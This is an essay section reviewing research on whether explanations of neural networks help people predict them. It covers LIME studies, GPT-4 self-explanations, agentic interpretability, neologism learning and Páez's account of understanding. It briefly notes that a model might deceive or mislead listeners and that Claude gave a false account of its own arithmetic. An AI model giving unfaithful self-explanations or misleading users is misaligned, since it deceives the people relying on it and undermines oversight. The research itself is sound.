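Researchers tested five kinds of explanation. LIME, which approximates the network near one input by a weighted sum of a few features, raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, plus or minus 8.83. Showing people a similar stored example raised their accuracy in counterfactual tests by 9.53 points, plus or minus 8.55. The researchers made 20 comparisons, grouping the same answers by type of data and then by type of test, and found no other clear improvements. About one such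 result would be expected by chance even if none of the explanations worked. The margins of error were also wide enough to hide moderate benefits from the other methods.

In one example, the network rated "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the explanation was that the word "bittersweet" guaranteed this rating. Participants then had to predict the rating of a version that began "A teary film" and had several other words changed. The explanation didn't help, because people who know that a word guarantees a rating still can't work out what the rating will be without that word.

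Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network "thought what it did". The ratings did not predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating one point higher was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A combination of four methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

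### More confidence, hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual test with GPT-4, a large language model. Their 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and the model's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. In a second phase, they also saw the model's own explanation of its first answer. The researchers told participants to predict what the model would say, even if they thought that answer was wrong.

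People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 when they had the explanations, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. The paper's abstract says that explanations consistently improved people's predictions, but the body more accurately calls the improvement modest and uneven. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the new question added helpful context. When the new question reversed an assumption in the old one, accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, still worse than guessing.

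The participants' comments suggest that they did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question, and that in other cases a plausible detail misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers to people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A reader of a fluent explanation may feel able to predict the model's answers without having learned what rule, if any, it follows.

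Hong and Roth also had language models take the test. Explanations improved a weaker model's predictions by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Researchers who tested explanations only on language models could therefore greatly overestimate what people learn. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises the further problem that a model standing in for a person can bypass the explanation.

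A similar gap appeared in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where people answered questions with help from an AI system. Seeing the system's answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanations that followed raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy further. This study measured people's ability to answer the questions correctly rather than their ability to predict the system.

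People can accurately predict an algorithm's behaviour when they find the right account of it. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) compared participants' accounts of an algorithm with its actual objective. Participants whose accounts matched completely predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy, and those with a close match reached 90%. Most participants never found a correct account, but those who did rarely had difficulty applying it. Many others predicted well with a partly or wholly wrong account, so accurate prediction does not prove that someone understands how an algorithm works.

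Simulatability is therefore a minimum test. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. It uses a task in which neither background knowledge nor visual intuition helps, so people can beat chance only by learning something about the network's rule. Most ordinary tasks lack this safeguard. Hase and Bansal's participants predicted the model's output correctly 63 to 71% of the time, on average, before they saw any explanation.

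### Teaching by conversation and new words

Every reader in these experiments got the same explanations, whatever they already knew. Sokol and Flach argue in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) that people should instead reach understanding interactively, by questioning an explanation and adapting it to their needs. Schut and colleagues likewise suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them.

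In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation while keeping track of what each person knows. The model could detect a misunderstanding from a user's questions and try another example. They would measure success by how well the person came to understand the model.

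The proposal gives up completeness for interaction, and Kim, Hewitt and colleagues consider it less suitable for high-stakes cases in which the model might be deceptive. A model that has information about its listener's beliefs could also use it to mislead them. Evaluation would be difficult because each person's replies change the explanation they receive. The paper argues for this research but does not show that people learn more from such conversations than from a fixed explanation.

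Schut and colleagues point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. Kim's other proposal, made with Hewitt and Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), is to add such terms to a language model. The researchers use examples of the concept to train the list of numbers that represents the new word, and leave the model's other weights unchanged. In their demonstration, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made the answers more varied.

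A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), did the same for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers. The researchers also asked the model what a new word meant, then put its definition into the prompt in place of the word to see whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed even though they relied on words that seem unrelated to the concept to a human reader. A definition can therefore work for the model without telling people what the word means.

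These experiments show that a new word can control a model, but not that people can learn a new concept from such a word. Concepts such as length and flattery already have names in English. A word for one of AlphaZero's concepts would let players talk about it, but they would probably still need the example positions to learn what it means.

### Judging explanations by the understanding they produce

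Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should first say what it means for someone to understand a network, and then judge explanations by whether they produce that understanding. His main argument is about truth:

1. A scientific explanation has to be true, or discredited theories such as Ptolemy's astronomy would count as explanations.
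2. Nobody has the access to an opaque network that a true explanation of its decisions would require.
3. Understanding does not require that everything a person relies on is true.
4. So people may be able to understand a network through an account that is not a true explanation of it.

For the third premise, Páez relies on philosophers who think that understanding requires only the central claims to be true, and on Catherine Elgin, who thinks that even false models can help people understand. She calls the models that do so "felicitous falsehoods". Páez concludes that the best way to understand a network is to use a simpler model that approximates it. He also wants explanations to suit their users, since a doctor or a parole officer will not become a computer scientist. He complains that many researchers build explanations for themselves.

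The second premise is too strong as a general claim. Páez writes that nobody can trace a network's successes and failures to particular causal paths in its hidden layers, but researchers have since done this for parts of some networks. For example, Anthropic's researchers replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, and its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such tracing covers only a fraction of what a large model does, so people will need approximations for the rest.

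People can feel they understand an explanation that is false. Psychologists have found that people think they know how bicycles and zippers work until someone asks them to explain in detail. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), an experiment by Chromik and colleagues found that users given explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but predicted its decisions poorly. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that people best understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest, but those explanations were also more misleading about things left unsaid. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) warns that plausible but unfaithful explanations can give people a faulty picture of a system and lead them to trust it without good reason.

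The objection would defeat Páez's account if he measured understanding by how people feel or whether they are satisfied. He can avoid it by requiring that people be able to do certain things, but then he has to say which things. Sokol and Flach describe a distinction between functional understanding, such as knowing that a switch turns on a light, and structural understanding, such as knowing that the switch closes a circuit. Páez thinks functional understanding is not enough for explainable AI. A test in which people only predict outputs may not show which kind of understanding they have.

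To tell a useful simplification of a network from a false story about it, researchers would have to ask people to predict the results of interventions as well as ordinary outputs. For example, Claude falsely said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Someone who believed this could correctly predict its answers to ordinary sums, and would pass a simulatability test made up of them. But they would wrongly predict what happens when a researcher disables the path that estimates the rough size of the sum, because carrying the 1 involves no such path. The ideal gas model is also false, but it is a useful simplification because people know when it works and can use it to predict what happens when they compress or heat a gas.
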